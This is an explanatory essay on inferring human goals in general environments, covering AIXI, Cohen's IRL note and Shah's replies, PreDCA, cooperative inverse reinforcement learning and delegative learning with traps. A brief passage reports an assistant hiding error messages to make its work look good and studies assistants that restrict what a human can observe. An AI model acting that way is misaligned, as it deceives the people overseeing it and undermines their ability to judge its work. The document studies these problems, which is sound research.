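In the history-based framework, at each step t an agent takes an action a_t and receives an observation o_t from an environment. The history before step t is the sequence a_1, o_1, ..., a_(t−1), o_(t−1). An environment ν is any rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the history and the latest action. MDPs and POMDPs are special cases, but the rule needn't involve a state.

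The *universal prior* gives every computable environment the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. Averaging the predictions of all environments with these weights gives the *Bayesian mixture*:

ξ(o_1 ... o_t | a_1 ... a_t) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(o_1 ... o_t | a_1 ... a_t), with the sum running over all computable environments ν.

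If the true environment μ is computable, it is one of the terms in the sum, so the mixture ξ gives any sequence of observations at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The total log loss of ξ therefore exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. If the world takes a million bits to describe and the learner receives 30 video frames per second, it receives about 946 million frames in a year, and its average excess loss over that year is at most about 0.001 bits per frame.

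AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that acts on this mixture. Each observation includes a reward, and AIXI follows the policy π with the highest value of

Σ w(ν | h) V_ν(π).

Here w(ν | h) is the weight that Bayes' rule gives environment ν after the history h, and V_ν(π) is the expected future reward of policy π in ν. AIXI doesn't need to infer its goal, because it receives a reward with every observation. A learner watching a woman in a care home can use the same prior, but it receives only video frames, so it has to infer her goal as well as the environment.

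### Cohen's note

Michael Cohen wrote *IRL in General Environments*, a note of two and a half pages, between November 2018 and October 2019. Its discussion thread cites an article from the first of those months and mentions Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in the second, as forthcoming. Cohen was also working on ideal agents at the time, and ML Anthology lists a 2019 paper he wrote with Elliot Catt and Hutter on agents for general environments.

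Cohen objects to the finite-state Markov assumption. He also objects that researchers often don't explain how raw observations would become a record of actions and options. To show that filling these gaps isn't trivial, he discusses the difficulties that might arise with one of the simplest proposals for doing so.

In the thread, he explains that the usual descriptions of IRL make it feel almost finished, as if one only had to plug in a better reinforcement learning algorithm and add a separate tool that recognises human actions on video. He had not seen anyone proposing an IRL idea warn that the difficulty of recognising actions might jeopardise the whole approach. Steinhardt and Evans had discussed this difficulty in their essay on misspecified models, but his wider request was for fully specified proposals that critics could test.

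### A posterior over four unknowns

A fully specified proposal could look as follows. It combines standard parts and shouldn't be taken for Cohen's own. The learner watches without interfering and has seen the frames x_1 to x_t. A hypothesis has four parts: an environment ν, a map m from frames to actions, a utility function U and a planner p. By Bayes' rule,

P(ν, m, U, p | x_1 ... x_t) = (1/Z) · 2^(−K(ν, m, U, p)) · Π π(a_k | h_k) · ν(x_k | x_1 ... x_(k−1), a_k).

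The product runs over steps k from 1 to t. K(ν, m, U, p) is the length of the shortest program that specifies all four parts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The map m takes the frames up to x_k and returns the woman's action a_k, the options she had, and her own history h_k before she acted. The planner p turns her utility function U into her policy, π = p(U). Each step contributes the probability of her action times the probability of the frame that followed.

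The environment has to be a program that predicts the curtain, the nurse, the television and everything else in the frames except her choices. The universal prior is well suited to inferring this program, because a wrong one will eventually mispredict a frame.

The map has to perform every step described in the section on raw observations, from picking out the woman to listing her options. The frames test it only indirectly, in combination with an environment. If the map labels a raised arm as "presses the alarm" and the environment predicts a buzzer after every press, silence after a raised arm is evidence against the combination. The learner could respond by changing the map or by switching to an environment with a broken buzzer.

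The utility function scores her complete history, and the planner must describe her beliefs, biases and slips. The learner sees only the actions that the two produce together, and only through the map.

### Why good prediction doesn't select a goal

Suppose two hypotheses give every possible video the same probability, but the shortest program for one of them is 10 bits shorter. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in its favor. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is always 1, so no amount of video changes them.

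A third hypothesis might be 100 bits shorter than either of the first two but give each frame a probability 1% lower. It would lose 0.0145 bits per frame relative to them, so its 100-bit advantage would be gone after about 6,900 frames, or less than four minutes of video. Data quickly corrects a prior that favours bad predictions, but it can't help when the prior favours the wrong goal among hypotheses that predict equally well.

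Such rivals always exist. Mindermann and Armstrong showed this for the split between planner and reward, and the same reasoning applies to the split between the woman and her environment. The four parts of any hypothesis, including the right one, together determine a probability for every video, so a few more instructions turn them into a single program that predicts the frames directly. A rival hypothesis can use that program as its environment, with a map that gives the woman only one option at every step and a utility of zero everywhere. This rival treats her as part of the environment, like the curtain. It predicts the video exactly as well as the original, and it is longer by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated she is. It may be shorter, because it doesn't have to specify where she ends and the room begins.

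With unlimited data, then, the learner's probabilities for the woman's goals are its prior probabilities, restricted to the hypotheses that predict the frames correctly. This suggests using a universal prior only for the environment, because a larger set of hypotheses for the other three parts mostly adds alternatives that no video can rule out. A designer could restrict the map by labelling some footage by hand, and could admit only planners that do better than chance by the woman's own standards. The restriction on planners would exclude the "scenery" hypothesis, since someone with only one option can't do better than chance. These are normative assumptions that the universal prior doesn't supply.

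### What depends on the programming language

A compiler translates programs from one language into another, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of the compiler. This is harmless for prediction, because a 1,000-bit compiler raises the limit on the learner's total excess loss by only 1,000 bits. But if two goals predict the same behaviour, the switch could permanently shift the odds between them by a factor of up to 2^1,000 in either direction.

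A commenter in the thread on Cohen's note argued that a machine whose concepts differ from human ones will generalise from human behaviour in ways that no human would. For example, the goal "helping a friend" needs few bits in a language with a short word for it, but if the language's basic terms describe pixels, the goal "produce frames like these" might need fewer.

The prior also matters for an agent that receives rewards. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an unlucky or adversarial prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, the prior might put most of its weight on an environment in which any action except standing still leads to zero reward forever. As long as standing still earns some reward, AIXI with this prior stands still and never collects the evidence that would correct the prior.

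Leike also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is because, for any policy, some environment rewards only agents that follow it. Pareto optimality is therefore not a reason to prefer AIXI to other policies.

Other agents have stronger guarantees. *Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. Leike showed that the value of this strategy converges to that of the best policy. Because the agent sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely, it gathers evidence that AIXI might never look for. But the proof applies to an agent that sees its rewards. If two goals predict the same behaviour, drawing goals at random from a posterior wouldn't help the learner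 find out which one the woman has.

### What no computer can calculate

No program can compute K for every environment. To find the shortest program for an environment, one has to know which shorter programs would eventually produce it and which would run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. A computer can still approximate the mixture ξ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

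Leike showed that no procedure can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's actions. Leike also proved that a procedure can do this for an agent that only has to come within some small ε of the best value, because such an agent doesn't have to decide between actions that are almost tied. Even then, an observer couldn't be sure that the guesses had stopped changing.

Practical versions replace the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models. Researchers have used this approach to build a scaled-down AIXI that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. The posterior over four unknowns is harder to approximate, because most planners must solve a planning problem for every candidate goal.

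### Goals that score whole histories

AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, but people have goals that are awkward to write as sums. A utility function over histories is more flexible. For example, no reward machine can represent the goal of returning exactly as many cups as one borrowed, because a finite automaton can't count without limit. A short program can do this counting, so the universal prior gives the goal a fairly high weight.

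Histories are also limited because they contain only what the agent did and observed. Suppose a woman's sister is ill in another country. The woman wants her sister to recover, and would refuse a drug that made her falsely believe her sister had recovered. A utility function over the woman's own observations gives the same score to a true letter with good news and a perfect forgery, so it can't represent what she cares about unless some later observation reveals the difference.

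Bill Hibbard addressed this problem in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which concerns artificial agents that might tamper with their own inputs. He proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its history, then compute utility from the model. The woman's utility would depend on the sister in her model and not on the letter. As Hibbard acknowledged, the designer has to specify in advance what to look for in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet, so the method can't work in arbitrary environments.

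The two-step definition creates further ambiguity for a learner that infers goals, because two programs can predict the same observations with different internal variables. One might track the sister's health, while the other generates letters with the right statistics without representing her. The learner needs a reason to choose between the programs before it can express the woman's goal.

Wyeth and Hutter examined programs in the universal prior that compute forever without printing the next observation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The probabilities these programs give to the possible next observations add up to less than 1. For example, a hypothesis might give probability 0.6 to an outcome with utility 10 and 0.3 to one with utility 4, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

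On one reading, the missing 0.1 is the chance that the agent dies. The expected utility is then 7.2 plus 0.1 times the utility of a history that ends here, which comes to 7.2 if that utility is 0 and −2.8 if it is −100. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. They use the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here it assigns the missing 0.1 to the worse outcome, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. AIXI's usual value is a special case of the Choquet integral, but some expected utilities that the death reading allows can't be written as one.

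The choice would matter for inferring goals too. A man who avoids an unfamiliar mountain road may strongly want to avoid dying, or he may assume the worst about anything he can't predict. If the learner sees only that he stays off the road, both explanations fit.

### A learner inside the world it models

Unlike AIXI, which is separate from its environment, a learner in a care home is part of the building. *Embedded Agency* points out that such a learner has to use models that fit inside the world they describe. It can't hold a complete copy of that world, because the copy would have to include the learner and the copy itself. AIXI avoids this problem only because it isn't computable, so its list of computable environments never includes AIXI itself.

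Other agents make this harder. If the woman knows that a machine is watching her, she may act according to what she thinks it will conclude, so the learner needs hypotheses about someone who is predicting it. Leike studied an abstract version of this problem. A Bayesian agent learns to predict other agents if its prior gives their policies positive probability. It is hard to find a set of policies that also contains the ideal reasoners who use that set as their hypotheses. Leike constructed one that includes all computable policies. A procedure can approximate its members in the limit, as with the near-optimal version of AIXI.

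In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans and colleagues extended the idea to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. AIXI, by contrast, predicts observations and treats its actions as free choices. Each hypothesis an embedded agent considers describes a universe that produces the agent's actions along with everything else. The agent is therefore uncertain about what it will do, and its own behaviour is evidence about similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues show that idealised versions of these agents can form consistent predictions of one another, which allows some forms of cooperation that agents outside their environment can't achieve.

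For inverse reinforcement learning, such a framework could represent a demonstrator who reasons about the learner, a case the four-part posterior above leaves out because its learner only watches. But it doesn't make the woman's goals easier to identify, because the agents still know their own rewards, and a hypothesis that predicts actions and observations together has even less need to specify which parts of the universe are agents or what they want.

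### Reading goals from running programs

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), a way to find agents within the learner's hypotheses about the universe, whereas the four-part posterior needs a map from video frames. PreDCA rests on a theory of learners that are part of the physical world, which Kosoy and Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

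In this theory, a hypothesis describes the physical state of the universe together with the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if its physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. For example, a calculator that has just been asked for 7 × 8 runs that multiplication because its display would be different if 7 × 8 were 54, whereas a stone doesn't run it because the stone would look the same.

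A person's brain would then be running some program G whose outputs are her decisions. The other outputs that G could have given are her options, so the theory provides a way to define the action set. It also focuses on the program that produces actions rather than on single actions. Kosoy argues that this gives the learner more information in new situations, since the program also determines what the person would do there.

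To find the goal of G, the learner gives each utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well as G, as measured by U).

A goal gets a high weight if it is simple and a random policy would be unlikely to match G's success at it. Suppose the woman faces 20 choices between two options and always takes the one that leads to coffee. A policy that flips coins would match her with probability 2^(−20). If "get coffee" takes 12 bits to describe, its weight is 2^(−12) × 2^20 = 256. A utility function that is zero everywhere might take only 2 bits, but every policy does equally well on it, so its weight is 1/4. "Avoid coffee", at 13 bits, has a weight of 1/8,192, because any policy avoids coffee at least as well as she did.

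The formula therefore distinguishes a goal from its opposite, which ordinary Bayesian inference over planners and rewards could not do. It can because it includes the normative assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

The formula can also favour goals that nobody would recognise. One reader of the proposal suggested the utility function "act exactly as this brain would". Suppose the woman takes the coffee option only 75% of the time, and that a program for her brain, including whatever produces her lapses, takes a million bits. Each choice between two options adds 1 bit of evidence for "act exactly as this brain would", because a coin flip would match it half the time, but only about 0.19 bits for "get coffee". After about 1.23 million choices, the extra evidence outweighs the million bits and the formula favours "act exactly as this brain would", so a learner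 that accepted this goal would treat every lapse as something she wanted.

Choosing the random policies differently could prevent this. If policies with short programs are more likely, then her brain's own policy has a probability of at least about 2^(−1,000,000), and the evidence for the goal of imitating it can never exceed about a million bits. But a simple policy such as "always go towards the coffee" also becomes more likely, so the evidence for "get coffee" shrinks too. The evidence would then be strong mainly for goals that require a policy more complicated than the goal itself, such as winning at Go, and this might exclude many everyday wishes.

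The rest of PreDCA concerns whom the machine should help. An agent is a *precursor* of the machine if it could have prevented the machine from ever running. For example, a programmer who could have deleted the code is a precursor. The machine identifies the human precursors and acts on a combination of their utility functions. It discards any hypothesis containing a precursor that is not a human, an animal or an earlier AI system. This defends against hypotheses in which somebody is simulating the machine and choosing its observations to influence it. A universal prior includes many such hypotheses, and some may have short programs.

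*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* expresses doubt that the method could separate what people agree on from the quirks of their civilisation, because human biases may be too numerous and too systematic. This is the planner problem again, since a bias that affects nearly everyone produces behaviour that is hard to match by chance, and the formula would count that behaviour as evidence of a goal.

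Kosoy considers the strongest objection to be that infra-Bayesian physicalism requires an agent's preferences to obey a *monotonicity principle*, under which running additional computations can't make things worse. Yet most people think that a world with a suffering mind is worse than the same world without one. Kosoy has written that every solution she knows requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. She has since worked on another proposal, computational superimitation, and says that its theory needs far more development and its assumptions need extensive validation before anyone builds a system on it.

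### Whether the idealised learner is the right test

The main critic in the thread on Cohen's note is Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. He first objected to the suggestion that IRL researchers consider their method nearly complete. He didn't expect anyone who had spent at least a year at the center to think so, and he had written a series of essays partly to correct that impression. Cohen accepted that he had overgeneralised.

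They disagreed more deeply about method. Shah doubted that the right test is whether an AIXI-like agent would be safe. Making such an agent safe seemed hopeless to him, and he expected real systems to look nothing like it. Cohen replied with three propositions.

Proposition 1 is that an agent can achieve goals in our world only to the extent that its model of the world approaches the truth. Cohen measures the gap between model and truth by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits needed to encode what happens using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If the true chance of rain is 90% and a model always gives 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits per day. Cohen requires the agent's divergence to reach the same order of magnitude as a typical human's.

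Part of this has formal support. Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. But their proof assumes a fully observed, finite Markov environment where every state remains reachable, so it doesn't yet cover general environments.

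The divergence measure is a weaker part of the proposition because it weights every bit equally. Which of two cups holds a patient's medicine is one bit, while the movements of a curtain may take thousands. A machine that predicted the curtain perfectly but confused the cups would have a small divergence, yet it would be dangerous to let it give the patient medicine. People can't predict a video pixel by pixel, but they usually know which cup is which. The proposition is plausible if the divergence covers only the facts that matter for the agent's goals.

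*Proposition 2* is that Bayesian reasoning with a large enough set of models converges to the truth, so any competent agent's model comes to resemble the Bayesian one. The limit of K(μ) bits on the mixture's excess loss supports this for predictions of the next observation along the actual history. The limit doesn't cover actions the agent never takes, as the example of the AIXI that stands still shows. It also doesn't cover the woman's goal, since the frames may have no bearing on it.

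The proposition also assumes that the truth is in the set. Kosoy explains on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that infra-Bayesianism is meant to handle the case where it isn't, which reinforcement learning theorists had rarely studied. Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in that set. A hypothesis can therefore be right about some regularities of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

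*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests that with enough computing power, a human mind could fall within a learner's set of hypotheses while the world at large remains far outside it. Such a learner could predict a person well but her environment badly. In the four-part posterior, however, the parts share one likelihood, so a wrong environment can push the learner towards a wrong map or planner that compensates for the error.

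Rare events leave a further gap, because two models can both be very close to the truth and still differ greatly from each other. If a certain disaster is impossible, a model that gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance has a divergence from the truth of only 0.0014 bits. But a model that correctly rules the disaster out has an infinite divergence when measured from the first model. The two will agree about ordinary days, but an agent might act quite differently depending on which it used.

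*Proposition 3* follows from the other two. If an ideal Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include the truth would be unsafe under a proposal, then a real system based on that proposal will either be incompetent or resemble the ideal agent and be unsafe too. Cohen allows an exception if, for some special reason, a little confusion about the future would make the system avoid dangerous plans.

This doesn't follow for inferred goals. A Bayesian learner with a universal prior might conclude that the woman is just part of the environment, while a practical learner that considers only roughly rational planners concludes that she wants coffee. Both predict the frames equally well, so both count as competent under the first proposition, but they would do very different things for her. The argument works better if the ideal learner makes the same assumptions about maps and planners as the real one.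 Then any ambiguity that remains with unlimited data and computing power also remains with less of either, and a designer who hopes a real system will avoid it has to say which additional assumption would resolve it.

Cohen also expects that if an idea works for the ideal agent, practical approximations are relatively likely to work too. Latent action models are a less encouraging case, because a small code may record only the curtain, even though an unlimited one could also record the woman's hand.

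Shah responded to the three propositions by saying that dividing an agent into goals, a world-model and planning is the wrong way to divide it. Cohen then asked whether his argument would hold for proposals that do make this division, as IRL does. Shah answered that it plausibly would. He saw nothing obviously wrong with the argument, though he found it hard to judge an intuitive model he didn't share. He mentioned that Bayesian reasoning doesn't properly account for agents that are part of their environment, but didn't expect this to make much difference here.

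A trained neural network may have no separate component that holds its goals, so an analysis of AIXI may reveal little about it. Inverse reinforcement learning, however, separates the demonstrator's goals from its beliefs and planning by definition, and an ideal learner is a fair test of whether the method's answer is well defined. Shah's doubt then applies to the method itself, because if people's goals, beliefs and planning aren't clearly separate either, the learner is looking for a utility function that may not exist.

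They also disagreed about how much the ambiguity matters. Cohen noted that when the data can't identify the utility function, a Bayesian learner never becomes certain of it. Shah asked why the learner would need to be, if it was certain of the policy. Certainty about her policy is enough for a machine that only has to do what the woman would do. But if the machine is supposed to act where she can't, or better than she does, two utility functions that explain her behaviour equally well can require opposite actions.

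## Acting while the goal is uncertain and mistakes are permanent

Unlike a learner that only watches a person, one that helps her has to act while it is still uncertain about her goal, and in a general environment it can't undo everything it does.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two levers. In one environment, pulling the left lever earns a reward of 1 every time, but pulling the right lever even once puts the agent in a *trap*, a state it can never leave and where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the levers' roles are swapped. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart before its first pull, so no rule for choosing that pull is safe in both.

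The usual measure of a learning algorithm is its *regret*, the best policy's total reward minus the algorithm's. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. After an agent enters a trap, its regret grows in proportion to time whatever it does next, even if it can observe its rewards and so knows its goal.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that there are no traps, as the average-reward method did by requiring an ergodic environment. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or measure each episode's loss from wherever the agent starts it. By the latter measure, a robot that breaks its arm in the first episode only has to match the best one-armed robot in the second. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind for broad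 classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they try everything. An agent can also be too cautious, like the AIXI agent whose prior makes it stand still forever. To avoid both failures, an agent needs knowledge that it can't safely gather for itself but that a person may be able to supply.

### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) gives the machine the fixed objective of earning reward for the human. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to address two problems with using ordinary IRL to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that adopted the reward it inferred from watching a person get coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts as if she were alone, but someone who wants help would explain things and show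 the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game played by a human and a robot. At the start, a parameter θ that describes what the human wants is drawn from a distribution both players know, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action, and see what the other did. The next state depends on the current one and on both actions. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the human's action, and a_R is the robot's.

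Uncertainty about the goal gives the robot a reason to be careful with permanent actions. Suppose it is tidying its owner's room and finds a box of old letters. Throwing them out is worth 1 if she wants the space and −20 if she treasures them, keeping them is worth 0, and asking her first reduces the value by 0.1. If the robot is 90% sure that she wants the space, throwing them out is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, while asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it is 99.9% sure, throwing them out is worth about 0.98 and asking about 0.90, so it doesn't ask. If the robot is this sure only because its prior over θ is wrong, it may throw out letters she treasures.

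Finding the best pair of policies for two players with different information is usually extremely expensive, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In CIRL, θ is the only private fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) spells out the resulting POMDP:

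- Its hidden state is the state of the world together with θ.
- Its action is an action for the robot together with a rule that tells the human what to do for each value of θ.
- Its observation is the human's last action.

If there are |S| world states and |Θ| values of θ, the POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the world state and the robot's belief about θ. But the coordinator has many possible actions, because each one combines a robot action with a rule that assigns a human action to every value of θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3^10 = 59,049 such rules.

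The human's best policy in this game may differ from what she would do alone. Suppose she values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so alone she would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's items after losing only 0.02 on her own. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An ordinary IRL learner would take the same choice to mean that θ is exactly 0.5.

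Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid and then lets it drive itself. In an expert demonstration, the human steers straight to the best spot and stays there. In an instructive one, the human also visits the second-best area. In tests with 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the instructive demonstrations. But the simulated humans knew how the robot learned. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a real person may find it easier to do a task well than to work out how best to teach it to a robot.

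CIRL drops the assumption that the demonstrator ignores the learner, but it keeps most of the others. Both players see the state, their actions are labelled, and the transition probabilities are known, so the robot never has to find out which lever leads to the trap. Treating the whole history as the state would make the game fully general, but the robot would then have to know in advance how the world responds to every possible history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that nobody can program the human to follow her half of the policy pair.

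### Larger games and hidden information

Researchers now often call such games *assistance games*. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a learner that acts at the same time as a human who knows the reward but may respond imperfectly. Acting helps the learner infer the reward because changing its policy changes the environment the human responds to. Her behaviour in the new environment can distinguish between rewards that explained her behaviour in the old one equally well.

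*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the two players to have different rewards. In its example, a car and a pedestrian cross the same junction on the way to different destinations. An inner loop fits the pedestrian's reward to her recorded behaviour, and an outer loop adjusts the car's policy to earn more of the car's own reward. The algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K after K rounds. But it collects new trajectories in every round, so it has to repeat the same crossing many times, even after a collision.

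When a human sees only part of the world, an assistant can also limit what they observe. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) calls an assistant's action *observation-interfering* if another action would have given the human a more informative view of the state. In the earlier example of human feedback, the assistant hid error messages because it was optimising how its work looked. Even an assistant that shares the human's true reward can have a reason to interfere. Suppose the tea has run out. If the woman can see this, she takes coffee whichever drink she prefers, and the assistant learns nothing about her preference. If it hides the empty tin, she reaches for her favourite, and it learns what to buy for the rest of the year. If the game lets them communicate, it could ask her instead.

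Most of the early games had only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a building game in Minecraft in which the human has one of about 10^400 possible structures in mind and the assistant has to infer which. Working with a model of human players learned from data, the assistant itself completed about 27% of the goal on structures it hadn't seen in training. It outperformed an assistant trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This shows that an assistant can be useful even when the set of possible goals is very large. However, the game still supplies the states and actions, and a misplaced block does little harm.

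### Handing over risky decisions

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* deals with traps. At each step the agent either acts or hands the decision to an advisor, normally a human. When it delegates, the advisor's action takes effect and the agent observes it. The agent can see its rewards, so it needs to learn which actions are safe but doesn't need to learn what the goal is.

The advisor must be *sane*, meaning that she never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run, and in every state she takes an optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε. This requirement is weak enough that she can still be quite bad at the task. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who chooses at random is sane, so an agent that always delegated to her could do very poorly.

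The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which specifies the transition probabilities and the advisor's policy. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each, it draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and adopts an optimal policy for it. Before every action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If any of them rules this out, the action could be a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. It then updates its beliefs on what it saw and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

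In the two-lever example, a sane advisor always pulls the safe lever. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the advisor would never pull the lever that is safe under that hypothesis if the other one were true, so the agent delegates to her. It rules out the wrong hypothesis by seeing which lever she pulls, and doesn't need her again.

Kosoy proves a guarantee for finite MDPs with traps and without resets. It bounds the agent's regret, measured as a share of the highest possible total reward, and the number of times the agent delegates. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the regret bound falls in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the delegation bound grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so making it 10,000 times longer cuts the regret bound to a tenth and raises the delegation bound tenfold. Both bounds also grow roughly as N^1.5, where N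 is the number of hypotheses. The designer has to set the agent's thresholds in advance for a particular horizon.

Plaut and others had already shown that an agent can avoid catastrophes by asking for help, but had not considered whether it would earn much reward. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) proves a related result. In its setting, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe also has regret that grows more slowly than time, in any MDP. The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for general MDPs. Kosoy's guarantee covers only a finite list of candidates.

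### When a sane advisor isn't enough

Kosoy showed in 2017 that the delegative guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrary environments. Her counterexample has three actions, a, b and c, and two observations, o+, which gives a reward of 1, and o−, which gives none. The agent sees only o− until it first takes action c. If it does so at step τ, it can earn rewards only during the next τ steps. The chance of o+ at each of those steps is the share of a among the actions before τ in environment A, and the share of b in environment B.

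Suppose γ is about 0.9993, which makes step 1,000 the best time to commit. In environment A, taking a 1,000 times and then c earns 1,000 rewards. Replacing one a with b lowers the chance of o+ from 1 to 0.999 for 1,000 steps, which reduces the total by one reward on average. A sane advisor may make such a small mistake, because sanity rules out only lasting damage. So an advisor who knows when to commit but flips a coin between a and b until then counts as sane in both environments.

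For the first 1,000 steps, the agent can't learn which environment it is in, because every observation is o− and the advisor's choices are coin flips in both. If the agent mixes a and b evenly, it earns about 500 rewards. If it always takes a and then commits, it earns 1,000 in environment A and none in B. Delegating at step 1,000 could reveal the environment, because after 1,000 a's the advisor would commit in A but not in B. But by then an agent in B has already wasted its best opportunity. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the agent still loses a constant fraction of the attainable reward in at least one environment.

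No single choice of a or b is a trap, but a thousand wrong choices together have the same effect as one. A finite MDP can't reproduce this environment for every τ, because its states would have to record an unbounded count, as in the borrowed cups example. The guarantee might hold again if the advisor also had to avoid small losses far in the future. Kosoy suggests a condition of this kind but warns that it may be too strict.

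### Delegating when only the advisor knows the goal

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier essay by Kosoy, asks more of the advisor and obtains a guarantee for general environments. The agent doesn't see the reward, and only the advisor knows what it is, so the setting is a special case of CIRL. The advisor must be *β-rational*, which means that after every history

P(a) ≤ exp(β(Q(a) − V)) · P(a*).

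P(a) is the advisor's probability of taking action a, a* is her most likely action, Q(a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and V is the highest value available. Values range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every step. Boltzmann-rational advisors meet this condition. The condition implies that the advisor's most likely action is always optimal, and that she makes mistakes that lose a lot of value less often than mistakes that lose little.

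If the horizon is t steps, β has to grow faster than t^(2/3), so the advisor must be more careful over longer horizons, where a trap does more damage. The agent delegates whenever every action's expected loss under its current beliefs is above t^(−1/3)/β. The number of delegations grows at most as t^(2/3), so they take up a shrinking share of the horizon. As t grows, the agent's total reward approaches the best possible if its countable list of hypotheses includes the true one.

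Suppose the stronger assumption holds in the counterexample, with a horizon of a million steps and a β of 100,000. One wrong choice between a and b at the start lowers the value by about 0.36 millionths. A β-rational advisor must then choose the right action at least exp(0.036) = 1.037 times as often as the wrong one, or about 50.9% of the time against 49.1%. Over 30,000 delegations, the right action would lead by about 540, with a standard deviation of about 170, so the agent would probably discover which environment it was in after only 3% of the horizon.

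The agent also avoids much of the ambiguity that a passive learner faces. If two goals would make the advisor behave identically after every history, her most likely action is optimal for both, and the agent doesn't have to choose between them. But β-rationality is a very demanding normative assumption. Someone who usually puts off a medical check-up that she needs violates it, because her most likely action is a mistake.

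The theorem also allows for *corruption*, such as someone tampering with the advisor's messages or the agent manipulating her. The advisor must avoid corruption as strenuously as if it would lead to the worst possible behaviour. Kosoy calls the assumptions about the advisor unrealistically strong. One extension covers an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. If her beliefs are well calibrated under the agent's prior, the agent does as well as possible according to those beliefs, so it may still enter a trap she doesn't know about.

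### Imitation without resets

A machine can also imitate the person instead of inferring the goal. Earlier guarantees for imitation relied on restarts, which for a driving program would mean getting a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give an algorithm that needs neither restarts nor Markov states, so both the environment and the demonstrator's policy may depend on the whole history.

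The imitator has a countable list of possible policies for the demonstrator, with a prior weight for each. It updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At every step it ranks the policies from highest to lowest weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 and α = 0.1, it keeps the first two.

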